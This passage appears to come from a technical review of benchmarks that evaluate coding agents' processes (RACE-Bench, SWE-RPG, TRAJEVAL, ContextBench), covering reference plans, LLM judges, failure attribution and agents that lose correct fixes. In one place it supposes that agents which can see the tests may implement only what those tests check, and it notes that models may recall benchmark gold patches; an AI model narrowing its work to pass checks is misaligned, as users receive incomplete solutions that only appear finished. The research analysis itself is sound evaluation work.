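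Mehtiyev and Assunção show that this can be misleading. They studied 9,374 traces from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, and for every agent the failed runs were longer than the successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents resolved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. The failed runs had been longer overall mainly because hard tasks take longer. Comparing agents on the same task removes the difference in difficulty, but it can still mislead because the stronger agents may also be the more thorough ones.

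RACE-Bench's alignment scores might not reverse in this way. Every agent attempted every task, so Liu and colleagues could check this by comparing successful and failed runs on the same request. Their published averages do not include that comparison.

Even on a single task, it is hard to show that a particular step caused a failure. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to an issue. The researchers restarted runs from recorded points to estimate how much one step changed the outcome, but the effects were too weak to identify the decisive step with a practical number of restarts. Outcomes varied mainly from task to task. When an LLM judge could see what happened after a step, its blame shifted systematically. The paper concludes that such judgments often reflect whether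 a step looks relevant to the task rather than whether it affected the result.

Wang and colleagues tested for causes more directly by correcting an agent's mistakes. They looked for false claims, such as a wrong belief about what a function returns, in the reasoning behind 188 incorrect patches, and traced 127 of the patches to at least one such claim. They then replayed runs, correcting a claim just before the agent submitted its patch. In 89.0% of cases the agent fixed the defect linked to the claim, although the patch usually still failed for other reasons. Counting false claims would not have worked, because 96.7% of successful runs also contained them. A similar test for RACE-Bench would give an agent the reference step it had missed and check whether its next patch passed.

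### Why successful runs miss almost half of the steps

Successful runs cover only 52% to 57% of the reference steps. This is odd, because the audit of the references was supposed to accept a step only if the request would be impossible to satisfy without it. There are three ways to explain it, and all of them may apply:

- Some steps are not essential. In the CSV example, an agent can format the times itself without reusing the library's existing format.
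- The matching rules miss steps that the agent carried out, like the check for an empty timesheet.
- The tests accept incomplete solutions, and agents that can see the tests may implement only what those check.

Liu and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation. They argue that a request can have many correct implementations, so recall measures alignment with one accepted solution. They also report several checks to defend the scores.

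Liu and colleagues report that 94% of the reference's specific tasks and 98% of its steps can be derived from what the agent receives, without hidden information such as the developers' discussion. Hidden information is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low step scores, since it could account for about 2% of the steps and successful runs miss more than 40%. But even when a step can be derived, there may be other reasonable choices.

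The evaluation itself could also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked 100 evaluations and confirmed 97. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, which is also too low to explain the missing steps. However, this check doesn't test whether the rules are sensible. A reviewer who applied them to the empty-timesheet example would confirm that there is no match, because the two steps have different types.

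Liu and colleagues examined implementation diversity in 457 records of passing runs. Of these, 127 (27.8%) were not fully aligned with the reference. A language model classified 89 of the 127 (70.1%) as real diversity, meaning that the agent had solved the task in a different but valid way. This supports the view that a mismatch is often harmless, but no person checked the model's classifications. The other 38 cases need a different explanation, such as an error in the reference or the matching.

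The 27.8% is also hard to reconcile with the step scores. If the other 72.2% of records had matched every reference step, average step recall across all the records would be at least 72%, but it is 53% across all successful runs on the full benchmark. Either the 457 records are unusually close to their references, or "fully aligned" is a looser standard than matching every step. If it is looser, much of the shortfall in step recall remains unexplained.

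### One model in every role

On top of its other roles in RACE-Bench, DeepSeek judged the matches, so it often compared two descriptions that it had written itself.

Evidence from other tasks gives some reason for concern. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between answers of equal quality. DeepSeek V3.2 chose its own answer, regardless of order, in 56.6% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it consistently chose a designated one only 34.1% of the time. This gap was the second largest in the study. But only 3 of the 100 questions involved writing code, and the judge in RACE-Bench decides whether two descriptions mean the same thing, not which is better.

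Shared mistakes could matter more than favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. If DeepSeek misread a request when writing the reference and an agent misread it the same way, RACE-Bench would count the shared mistake as a match. The audit by GPT-5.2 gives some protection because that model comes from a different company.

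The results on RACE-Bench Lite show no clear advantage for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues also ran the three agents with GPT-5.2 and with GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Among patches that applied but failed the tests, step recall averages 30% with DeepSeek, 30% with GLM-4.7 and 33% with GPT-5.2, and goal scores average 9.4, 8.7 and 9.4 respectively. A strong bias towards DeepSeek should have produced higher scores for its runs. There could still be a weaker bias, because GPT-5.2 may have written better patches and some groups contain as few as 13 runs. Having a second model judge the same matches would be a more direct test.

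### Using the scores to change an agent

If alignment scores can locate an agent's weakness, they should help someone fix it. TraeAgent is an obvious candidate because its file scores suggest a weakness in localization, which means finding where in a project to make a change. Its patches that applied but failed covered only 64.0% of the necessary files, and 56.8% of the files it listed were irrelevant.

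In a follow-up case study of 16 tasks, Liu and colleagues changed how TraeAgent localizes code. The change brought both improvements and regressions. This is plausible because an agent that keeps to fewer files will make fewer unnecessary edits but may miss a file it would otherwise have found.

The study does not report a rerun of the unmodified agent, so some of the changes in either direction may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of the same agent. Mistral's coding model Devstral 2 resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it resolved 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time, so about 27% of the tasks had mixed results. At that rate, about 4 of 16 tasks would have mixed results over five runs. Running both versions of TraeAgent several times on the same 16 tasks would show whether the new localization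 made a difference beyond this variation.

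## SWE-RPG: reference plans tested by whether code can be written from them

A reference plan can include unnecessary steps or omit necessary ones. The audit of RACE-Bench looked mainly for unnecessary steps. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps by having a coding agent write code from each step of the plan. Unlike RACE-Bench, it also includes references for requirements that the issue does not state.

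SWE-RPG has 163 tasks from 31 projects, 85 in Java and 78 in Python. Of these, 113 are bug fixes and 50 are new features. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 2,000 accepted pull requests that no existing benchmark used, and dropped those with unstable tests or with references that failed their checks. The agent receives the project and the original issue but cannot see the tests.

One task, OpenRefine-6609, comes from OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data. Users can import tables from TSV files, which are like CSV files but have tabs between the columns. An option called `trimStrings` removes spaces from the beginning and end of each cell. The issue reports that a TSV import removes these spaces even when the option is off. The benchmark adds the following material:

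| Part | Contents for OpenRefine-6609 |
|---|---|
| Clarification | Should the fix change whitespace handling for all such formats? No, only for TSV, and CSV imports must stay as they are |
| Plan, step 1 | Find the TSV branch in `SeparatorBasedImporter.parseOneFile` |
| Plan, step 2 | Stop Univocity, the library that reads the file, from removing leading and trailing whitespace |
| Gold patch | Two added lines, one for leading and one for trailing whitespace |
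| Tests | Include one that imports a file and checks that the spaces survive |

### Requirements that the issue leaves out

Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced software engineers from large technology companies to decide which missing requirements matter. They asked what developers need to know before they write code, what they have to find out for themselves, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. They derived six categories and 57 sample questions with answers from the interviews. The example questions below are invented and concern the request to export timesheets as CSV.

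| Category | Average number per task | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Should the export include unfinished entries? |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Does a lunch break count as working time? |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Which versions of Python must the code support? |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | Should the function return text or write a file? |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Which module should contain the new function? |
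| Data-structure semantics | 0.54 | Does the library store durations in minutes or hours? |

GPT-5.4 then read each issue, the project and the accepted pull request, and wrote questions and answers about information missing from the issue. A second agent checked that each answer was supported by evidence, agreed with the reference plan and did not reveal the code. Two of the researchers reviewed every result. Each task has an average of 4.53 of these clarifications.

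Earlier research on vague issues mostly had to create the vagueness artificially. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), for example, used shortened versions of issues from SWE-bench Verified. It left out issues that were vague to begin with because they had no complete version to compare them with. SWE-RPG comes close to supplying that complete version for real issues.

But the checks do not show that an agent could have worked out each requirement, because the evidence behind an answer can include the developers' patch and their discussion of it, neither of which the agent receives. In the OpenRefine task, an agent can reasonably infer that CSV imports should stay the same, because the issue's only complaint is about TSV. The name of a new function is much harder to infer if the developers chose it while writing the patch.

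### Writing code from each step

GPT-5.4 also wrote the plans. Each step gives a goal, the relevant files, the intended changes and the constraints that the code must respect. Zhou and colleagues then tested the steps in order:

1. An alignment agent matches each step to the part of the gold patch that carries it out.
2. A coding agent follows one step and writes a patch.
3. An LLM judge decides whether this patch is equivalent in meaning to that step's part of the gold patch.
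4. If it is not, another agent works out what the step lacked and revises it.

Two of the researchers reviewed the finished plans.

This tests sufficiency, meaning whether the plan contains enough information to produce the code. The RACE-Bench audit tested whether each step was necessary, so that the request would be impossible to satisfy without it. The two tests catch different faults, as the table of variations on the OpenRefine plan shows. The last two rows are invented.

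| Plan | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Passes, because step 2 leads to both lines of the patch | Step 2 passes, because without it the spaces still disappear |
| Step 2 mentions only leading whitespace | Fails, because the code still removes trailing spaces | Step 2 passes, because the request does cover leading spaces |
| A third step rewords a comment that the developers also reworded | Passes, because the agent can reword the comment | The third step fails, because the import works without it |

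RACE-Bench has gaps of the kind in the second row. Reviewers examined 100 of its tasks for Liu and colleagues and found that, in eight of them, the reference omitted functions or steps that the request or the tests required. The omissions totaled six functions and two steps.

A plan can pass both tests without being the only good plan. Another programmer might pass the user's `trimStrings` setting on to Univocity, so that the library removes spaces only when the option is on. That would also solve the problem in the issue, although it would not follow step 2 literally. Several plans can each be sufficient and have no unnecessary steps, and testing one does not show whether the others would pass.

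The sufficiency test also favours detailed plans. When a step fails, an agent revises it until a coding agent can reproduce the developers' code, and the easiest way to do that is to specify more of the code. The average plan has 2.06 steps and 11.80 constraints, and the average gold patch has about 57 lines, so there is roughly one constraint for every five lines. A plan that dictated the patch line by line would pass easily, but it would be a poor standard for judging how another programmer planned the work.

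The comparison with the gold patch is also a problem because the patch may not satisfy the whole request. For example, a plan that reproduced the incomplete patch for sympy-12171 would pass. Running the project's tests on the code written from the complete plan would add evidence that doesn't depend on an LLM judge, but it would miss any part of the request the tests don't cover.

### Coverage and the first deviation

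Zhou and colleagues use the references in two ways, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for both.

The first measurement is coverage, a form of recall. Zhou and colleagues divide the clarifications and the plan into pieces of information. The pieces from the plan concern the goal, the location of the change, the approach, the constraints and how to validate the result. For each piece from either source, the judge reads a shortened trace and decides whether the agent covered it.

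SWE-RPG's judge may accept different files, names, designs and orders of work if they meet the same responsibility and respect the project's constraints. An agent that passed `trimStrings` to Univocity should therefore get credit for preserving the spaces. RACE-Bench is stricter, and would penalise the timesheet agent for leaving out `safe_divide`. SWE-RPG's judge agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 50 pieces of information.

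SWE-RPG measures coverage but not over-prediction. An agent that lists every requirement it can think of may cover more of the reference, and it loses nothing for irrelevant ones.

The second measurement applies only to failed runs. The judge assigns each one to the earliest stage at which the agent deviated from what the task needed: understanding the requirements, planning or implementation. A fourth category contains other failures, such as timeouts. The judge chose the same category as people for 46 of 50 failed runs, which is good agreement for a small sample. This checks only whether the judge can find the first deviation, not whether that deviation caused the failure.

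### What the runs showed

Zhou and colleagues tested three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode, with six models each. Every combination attempted every task twice, for 5,868 runs in total. The average resolve rate was 31.5%. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 averaged 46.6% across the three scaffolds and DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.7%, while the other four models averaged between 22.3% and 29.2%. The best combination was OpenCode with Kimi K3, at 49.7%.

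Across the 18 combinations, the judge assigned the following shares of all runs to each stage:

| Stage of first deviation | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5% | 46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5% | 17.8% |
| Implementation | 7.4% | 37.4% |

Requirements were the largest category of failure for most combinations. Requirements and planning failures together made up 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failed runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering implicit requirements is the main bottleneck and a candidate for improvement.

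Agents covered the intent and scope of a request best and did worse on requirements closer to the code. Codex covered 42.0% of the points about code structure and 41.9% of those about data structures, averaged over the six models. Claude Code's lowest score was 54.2%, for code structure.

### Does the first deviation explain the failure?

Assigning each run to the first stage where it deviates biases the counts toward early stages. Suppose a run has a 40% chance of going wrong at each of the three stages, regardless of what happens at the others. The rule would assign 40% of runs to requirements, 24% to planning (0.6 × 0.4) and only 14.4% to implementation (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). Requirements would look almost three times as error-prone as implementation, although the agent was equally likely to go wrong at either stage.

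The averages in SWE-RPG allow a rough correction. If 46.7% of runs first went wrong in requirements or planning, the other 53.3% reached implementation without a recorded deviation. Of all runs, 31.5% succeeded, so the remaining 21.8% failed in implementation or for other reasons, which is 41% of the runs that reached implementation. By this measure, implementation looks about as serious a problem as requirements. The 41% may understate the problem, since the runs that got through the first two stages probably had easier tasks on average.

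The judge also doesn't look for deviations in successful runs, so it has no baseline. An agent working on the OpenRefine task might go straight to the TSV code, fix it and never mention CSV. If the run then failed because of a typing error, the judge might mark the agent as having missed the requirement about CSV, but it wouldn't check whether an agent that succeeded had considered the scope of the fix. The share of successful runs with similar omissions would show how much an omission matters.

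Evidence from other coding agents suggests that this share could be high. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that command-line agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Agents responded to some sign of an error before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. An early mistake may therefore matter less than whether the agent later notices it.

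Some methods for explaining failures take recovery into account. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs a model to check whether a later step fixed a suspected mistake, and whether an unbroken chain of causes leads from the mistake to the failure. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause more strictly, as the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. To test this, researchers have to change the step and rerun everything after it, as *CausalFlow* (2026) does. If an agent deviated on the scope of the OpenRefine fix and also forgot about trailing spaces, correcting only the scope would not make the test pass.

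Reading a trace is a weak substitute for such experiments. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best LLM judge found the responsible step with only about 14% accuracy on Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. Choosing among four categories is much easier than choosing one step in a long trace, so the judge in SWE-RPG should do better. But its agreement with people can't establish the cause, because the people were also reading traces.

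A comparison of two scaffolds in SWE-RPG gives another reason for caution. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex and Claude Code resolved similar shares of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%), but the judge attributed their failures differently. It attributed failure to requirements in 26.4% of Codex runs and to implementation in 23.9%, compared with 40.5% and 7.4% for Claude Code. The scaffolds may have led the model to fail in different ways, perhaps because one prompted it to examine the project more carefully. Or they may have recorded different amounts of the model's reasoning, so that similar mistakes looked like different kinds of failure.

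### What happens when agents receive the requirements

If missing requirements cause many failures, agents should do much better when given those requirements. Three studies of other benchmarks have tested this, with mixed results.

The largest improvement appears in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Its tasks normally come with written requirements and a description of the interface the code should provide. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of tasks with this material and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 22.7% and 8.2%. The paper attributes the difference to tests that expect particular names or behaviour and reject other valid solutions. If so, many of the failures without the extra material happened because the agents couldn't guess what the tests would check, not because they misunderstood what the user wanted.

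*Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Its agents took over projects whose requirements were scattered across a long history of conversations. Six combinations of model and scaffold attempted 37 tasks each, and 11 of the 222 runs (4.95%) met every condition for success. When the researchers gave agents a correct statement of the requirements instead of the history, 18 runs (8.11%) did. The share of runs that preserved the project's earlier requirements rose from 51% to 91%, but the share that passed the tests for the requested change rose only from 6% to 9%.

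In Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), *ICAE-Bench*, agents had to build a whole program from a vague request and could ask a simulated user for details. Four of the six models did best when they received the complete requirements document at the start. They did worse when the researchers instead added all the user's possible answers to the vague request. The answers contained the missing details, but in fragments that the agent had to organise.

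These studies differ too much from SWE-RPG to predict what would happen there. Zhou and colleagues already have the clarifications and the plans, so they could test this directly by giving agents only the clarifications, only the plan, or both, and comparing the resolve rates. A large improvement from the clarifications would be much stronger evidence of a bottleneck than the present failure shares.

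Even then, a missing requirement might be the issue's fault rather than the agent's. To tell which, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, write new tests for requirements that a benchmark's own tests don't check, and run them on patches that the benchmark accepted. If the task description doesn't state a requirement and most models skip it, they blame the description. Under this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, were underspecified.

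One of these tasks asked for a flag that shows whether a text window is following its newest entries. The description did not make clear what the flag should be when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 patches made it true if the window was at the end, while the reference solution made it false. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also skip a clear requirement, for example because nothing rewards them for meeting it. Still, counting how many of the six models covered each clarification in SWE-RPG would be an easy way to find doubtful clarifications. There may be many, since Codex covered fewer than half of the points about code structure and data structures.

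### Coverage and how much an agent writes down

Coverage of the plans varies greatly between scaffolds, but resolve rates do not. The table gives averages over the same six models.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 32.8% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of the location | 79.7% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| Coverage of the approach | 64.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| Coverage of constraints and validation | 41.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |

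OpenCode has the highest resolve rate and by far the lowest coverage. Its resolve rate differs from Claude Code's by only 0.2 points, which is too small to matter, but its coverage of the location and the approach is about half of Claude Code's. If coverage measured how well an agent planned, OpenCode should have resolved fewer tasks. An agent cannot fix a bug without changing code in a suitable place, and the judge may accept locations other than the developers'.

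The most likely explanation is that coverage partly measures how much the agent writes down. An agent that goes to the TSV branch and adds the two lines has planned well enough to fix OpenRefine, but it may get less credit than one that first explains where the bug is, why CSV should stay the same and how it will test the result. OpenCode probably does not skip planning altogether. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, where it ran with another model, it almost never made many edits without first calling a planning tool. Its plans may have been brief. Shortening the traces could also have removed useful evidence from one scaffold's logs more often than from another's.

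Coverage could still be informative within a single scaffold. Zhou and colleagues have a coverage score for every run, so they could check whether runs that cover more of the reference succeed more often on the same task, but their published averages combine successful and failed runs.

For all three scaffolds, coverage is highest for the location, lower for the approach, and lower still for constraints and validation. Zhou and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents know where to edit but don't fully work out how. The pattern resembles the fall from files to steps in RACE-Bench and has a similar weakness, because the trace shows where an agent made an edit but may not show that it considered a constraint unless the agent mentions it.

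### Why RACE-Bench and SWE-RPG disagree about requirements

Agents score more than 9 out of 10 on RACE-Bench for understanding the goal, even when they fail, while SWE-RPG finds that requirements are the main bottleneck. Both results can be right because the benchmarks measure different kinds of understanding. In RACE-Bench, an agent that writes "TSV imports should keep spaces when trimming is off" would get a high goal score on the OpenRefine task. SWE-RPG also checks whether the agent recognised that CSV imports should not change, which the issue does not state.

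The agents also start with different information. RACE-Bench provides the fail-to-pass tests, which can settle many details that the request leaves open, while in SWE-RPG the agent has to infer such details from the issue and the project. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the RACE-Bench requests with the tests, and it judged that the tests covered the request at least partly in 499 of 528 tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends testing the original issue and a more complete specification separately, since extra requirements change the task. The sharp fall in *SWE-Bench Pro* without the extra material suggests that this difference can be large.

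The type of task is a less convincing explanation. Most tasks in SWE-RPG are bug fixes, which usually leave fewer decisions open than the new features in RACE-Bench, so this difference alone should have made requirements look harder in RACE-Bench.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two benchmarks label failures. SWE-RPG counts interfaces, code structure and the meaning of data structures as requirements, and these make up 2.00 of the 4.53 clarifications in an average task. RACE-Bench has no category for implicit requirements, so many of the same decisions affect its scores for files, functions and steps. If an agent added the timesheet export to the wrong module, it would probably lose credit for a file or a function in RACE-Bench, and Liu and colleagues would count this as difficulty in turning a well-understood goal into code. The judge in SWE-RPG could count the same mistake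 as a failure to recover a requirement about code structure. The agents in SWE-RPG did best on intent and scope and worse on details closer to the code, as Liu and colleagues also found.

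## TRAJEVAL and ContextBench: comparing the code an agent reads and edits with the code the fix needed

Coverage scores in SWE-RPG seem to depend partly on how much an agent writes down. Two other methods mostly avoid this problem by judging what agents do instead of what they write. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAJEVAL, which compares the code an agent viewed and edited with the code the developers changed. The reference in *ContextBench* (2026) also includes unchanged code that a programmer needs to understand to write the fix.

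### Search, read and edit

TRAJEVAL divides a run into three stages. A program goes through the trace and collects one set for each:

- Search: Fᵥ, the files the agent viewed
- Read: Hᵥ, the functions that appeared when it viewed them
- Edit: Hₑ, the functions it edited

The reference comes from the gold patch. It consists of F, the files the developers changed, and H, the functions they changed. An average task in SWE-bench Verified has 1.4 such files and 2.1 such functions. Precision and recall then follow for each stage:

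Search: precision = |F ∩ Fᵥ| / |Fᵥ|, recall = |F ∩ Fᵥ| / |F|

Read: precision = |H ∩ Hᵥ| / |Hᵥ|, recall = |H ∩ Hᵥ| / |H|

Edit: precision = |H ∩ Hₑ| / |Hₑ|, recall = |H ∩ Hₑ| / |H|

Suppose the timesheet agent opens two files in full. `stats.py` contains `average_hours` and `total_hours`, and `report.py` contains `print_report` and `format_row`. The agent then edits `average_hours`. The developers edited the same function but also added `safe_divide` in a new file, `util.py`.

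| Stage | Developers | Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | `stats.py`, `util.py` | `stats.py`, `report.py` | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Read | `average_hours`, `safe_divide` | All four functions in the two files | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Edit | `average_hours`, `safe_divide` | `average_hours` | 1/1 | 1/2 |

The agent could not have viewed `util.py` or `safe_divide`, because neither existed when it started. It also loses precision for opening `report.py` to check whether any caller relied on the error.

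Real agents have much lower precision than this. In the three scaffolds that Kim and colleagues studied on SWE-bench Verified, average search precision was 8% to 12% and read precision was 4% to 6%. They conclude that agents inspect 8 to 12 times as many files as necessary. But they count a file as necessary only if the developers changed it, and a careful programmer also reads code she doesn't plan to change.

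The recall figures also have a problem. With the SWE-agent scaffold, average edit recall (68%) was higher than read recall (65%), although an agent normally has to read a function before editing it. New functions like `safe_divide` could explain the difference, since an agent can write them but not read them beforehand. The program may also miss some functions that agents view.

### Four kinds of failure

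TRAJEVAL assigns each failed run to the first stage where recall is below 0.5:

1. In a search failure, the agent viewed fewer than half of the changed files.
2. In a read failure, it viewed enough of the files but fewer than half of the changed functions.
3. In an edit-target failure, it viewed enough of the functions but edited fewer than half of them.
4. In an edit-quality failure, it passed all three checks, but its patch still failed the tests.

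If the timesheet agent's patch had failed a test, it would have counted as an edit-quality failure, because a recall of exactly 0.5 is enough to pass each stage.

Kim and colleagues applied this rule to the failures among 16,758 traces from seven models. Of these traces, 9,500 come from SWE-bench Verified and 7,258 from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The agents ran in SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, whose only tool is a command line. The table shows what share of failures were edit-quality failures for the five models the researchers call capable.

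| | SWE-bench: SWE-agent | SWE-bench: OpenHands | SWE-bench: LiveSWEAgent | PolyBench: SWE-agent | PolyBench: OpenHands | PolyBench: LiveSWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 33.3% | 28.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66.8% | 64.8% | 39.5% | 21.1% | 30.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 33.2% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 5.7% |
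| Qwen3-235B | 64.7% | 64.5% | 57.6% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 17.9% |

On SWE-bench Verified, 60% to 69% of these models' failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands were edit-quality failures. Kim and colleagues conclude that capable models fail mainly because they write bad patches, not because they can't find the right code.

This conclusion doesn't hold on PolyBench, where edit-quality failures never exceed 34%. When GPT-5 runs in SWE-agent, read failures make up 4.3% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified and 41.3% on PolyBench. Kim and colleagues suggest that projects in several languages make it harder to find files. Models may also remember where the fixes in SWE-bench Verified belong, since OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's gold patches.

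Part of the contrast could come from how TRAJEVAL identifies the changed functions. It takes their names from the headers in the gold patch, and a header sometimes names the function just before the one that changed. An agent that read and edited the right function would then appear to have missed it.

Even on SWE-bench Verified, a run can count as an edit-quality failure when the agent edited only half of the right functions. The procedure also counts edits the agent later undid, so the final patch may not touch any of the right functions. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of edit-quality failures for the capable models in SWE-agent fell to between 53% and 59%, but this was still the most common kind of failure for each model.

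The models are also dated. GPT-5 resolved only 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent. Today's best models fail on few of the benchmark's tasks, and they may fail in different ways.

### What goes wrong after the agent finds the code

The 914 edit-quality failures from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified came from all seven models. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures by how many of the gold patch's deleted lines and added tokens appeared in the agent's edits, and by how often the agent edited the files in the gold patch.

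| Theme | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence collapse: repeated edits that don't converge | 266 | 29.1% |
| Coherence collapse: a nearly correct edit that the agent later spoiled | 97 | 10.6% |
| Semantic error: the right place but the wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missing edge case | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

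Two of these rows contradict the definition of an edit-quality failure, which requires an edit recall of at least 0.5. An agent that edited the wrong function (161 runs) or never edited the right file (16 runs) should not have reached that recall. Some of the labels may be wrong, because the sorting rule assigns "wrong function in the right file" when nothing else fits. If the labels are right and these 177 runs belong in other categories, edit-quality failures make up 53% to 56% of each capable model's failures in SWE-agent, instead of 65% to 69%.

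The paper uses "coherence collapse" for runs in which an agent reaches the right code and then loses its progress. Kim and colleagues describe the repeated edits in these runs as three or more attempts, none of which survives in the final patch. However, their sorting rule counts the attempts without checking whether any survive. A run in which the agent misunderstood the bug would therefore count as a semantic error if the agent made one edit, but could count as coherence collapse if it made three and kept them all.

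The size of the category also depends on the thresholds. When the researchers varied these slightly, coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56% of the 914 failures and was not always the largest theme. However, when one researcher labeled 100 failures by hand without seeing the rule's labels, the two sets matched on 90, with a kappa of 0.80 for three broad classes. In all ten disagreements, the researcher's label was coherence collapse and the rule's was not, so the rule may undercount it.

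Kim and colleagues attribute 32.3% of the edit-quality failures on PolyBench to coherence collapse and 33.9% to semantic errors, yet they call coherence collapse the largest theme there as well.

Coherence collapse may happen because models lose track of what they are doing in long runs. The repeated edits fit this explanation, rising from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. Some of that rise occurs simply because a longer run leaves more room for a third edit. The spoiled fixes stayed at 10% to 11% regardless of length, which suggests they have another cause.

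### Fixes that agents wrote and then lost

An edit can share more than half of its tokens with the gold patch without being nearly correct, so Kim and colleagues compared the 97 spoiled fixes with the gold patches change by change. Five matched exactly, 25 were close, 66 matched partly and one was different.

One of the five exact matches is a run of Qwen3-32B on django-15277. In Django, a text field adds a validator that checks the length of its text, and the developers fixed the bug by adding the validator only if the field has a maximum length. The agent wrote exactly this fix. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same change again, replaced a larger piece of code and deleted a line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

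All five exact edits passed the full test suite when Kim and colleagues submitted them separately. They conclude that these runs would have succeeded with a checkpoint that saved any version passing the tests. But these five runs are only 0.3% of the 1,607 failures the researchers classified for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. If all 25 close matches were also correct, the share would be 1.9%.

The agent would also have to write its own test to check whether the bug is fixed. The simple checkpoint in the paper runs the fail-to-pass tests after each edit to a file in the gold patch, but the agent has access to neither the tests nor the patch. If its own test is poor, the agent could save a bad version.

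In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found similar losses with newer models. After every edit, they measured how much of the closest known correct patch was still missing from the project. In a run on django-14140, Gemini 3 Flash's first edit exactly matched a patch shared by 22 successful runs. The model then replaced this simple rewrite with a more complicated condition, kept adjusting it and failed.

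Undoing a correct fix can also be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the bug in astropy-12907 with its first edit, then reverted it to see how the original code behaved. This led the model to a second, unrelated bug in the same file, and its final patch fixed both. Stopping at the first passing version would have satisfied the benchmark but left the second bug in place. Across SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same resolve rate as Claude Opus 4.6, although the average progress it had temporarily lost peaked at about three times Opus's peak.

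### Using agreement between models as a hint

A reference made from the gold patch can grade a finished run but can't help an agent with a new bug. Kim and colleagues tested whether agreement between models could serve as the reference instead.

TRAJEVAL first tested how much GPT-5 would benefit from hints based on the gold patch, which is the developers' own fix. Whenever GPT-5 viewed a file that the gold patch changed, a message told it that the file was relevant. This raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.6 percentage points. The second test did not use the gold patch to choose the files. Instead, it listed the files that at least three of six other models had viewed while working on the same task, and GPT-5 received the message when it viewed a file on that list. The list included a file from the gold patch in 477 of the 490 tasks where the first test's message would have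 appeared, but on average only 52.4% of the files on a list were in the gold patch.

With these hints, GPT-5 resolved 69.0% of the 500 tasks, compared with 66.0% without them. It resolved 39 tasks that it had failed without the hints, and failed 24 that it had resolved without them. If the hints had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The study also had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement of three points. The hints may well help, but the result is too uncertain to rely on. They are also expensive because several other models have to attempt the task first.

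The test provides little evidence about coherence collapse, because the messages identify the relevant files but don't indicate when to stop editing. If anything, the 4.6-point gain shows that difficulty finding the right code still limits GPT-5 on some tasks.

### How experts trace the code behind a fix

TRAJEVAL's reference leaves out code that an agent has to understand but not change. *ContextBench* tries to include it. Its gold context is a set of files, code blocks and lines that are enough to resolve the issue, with as little else as possible. A block is a single definition, such as a function or a class.

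ContextBench has 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages. The researchers pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed duplicates and favoured tasks that few agents had solved or whose fixes were spread over many places. Six of the researchers and a group of experienced developers then spent four months tracing the gold contexts, averaging about 40 minutes per task.

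An annotator starts from the gold patch. For each changed place, they trace the functions it calls, the classes it uses or inherits from, and how data flows through it. They also look at the surrounding code and record the parts that matter for the fix.

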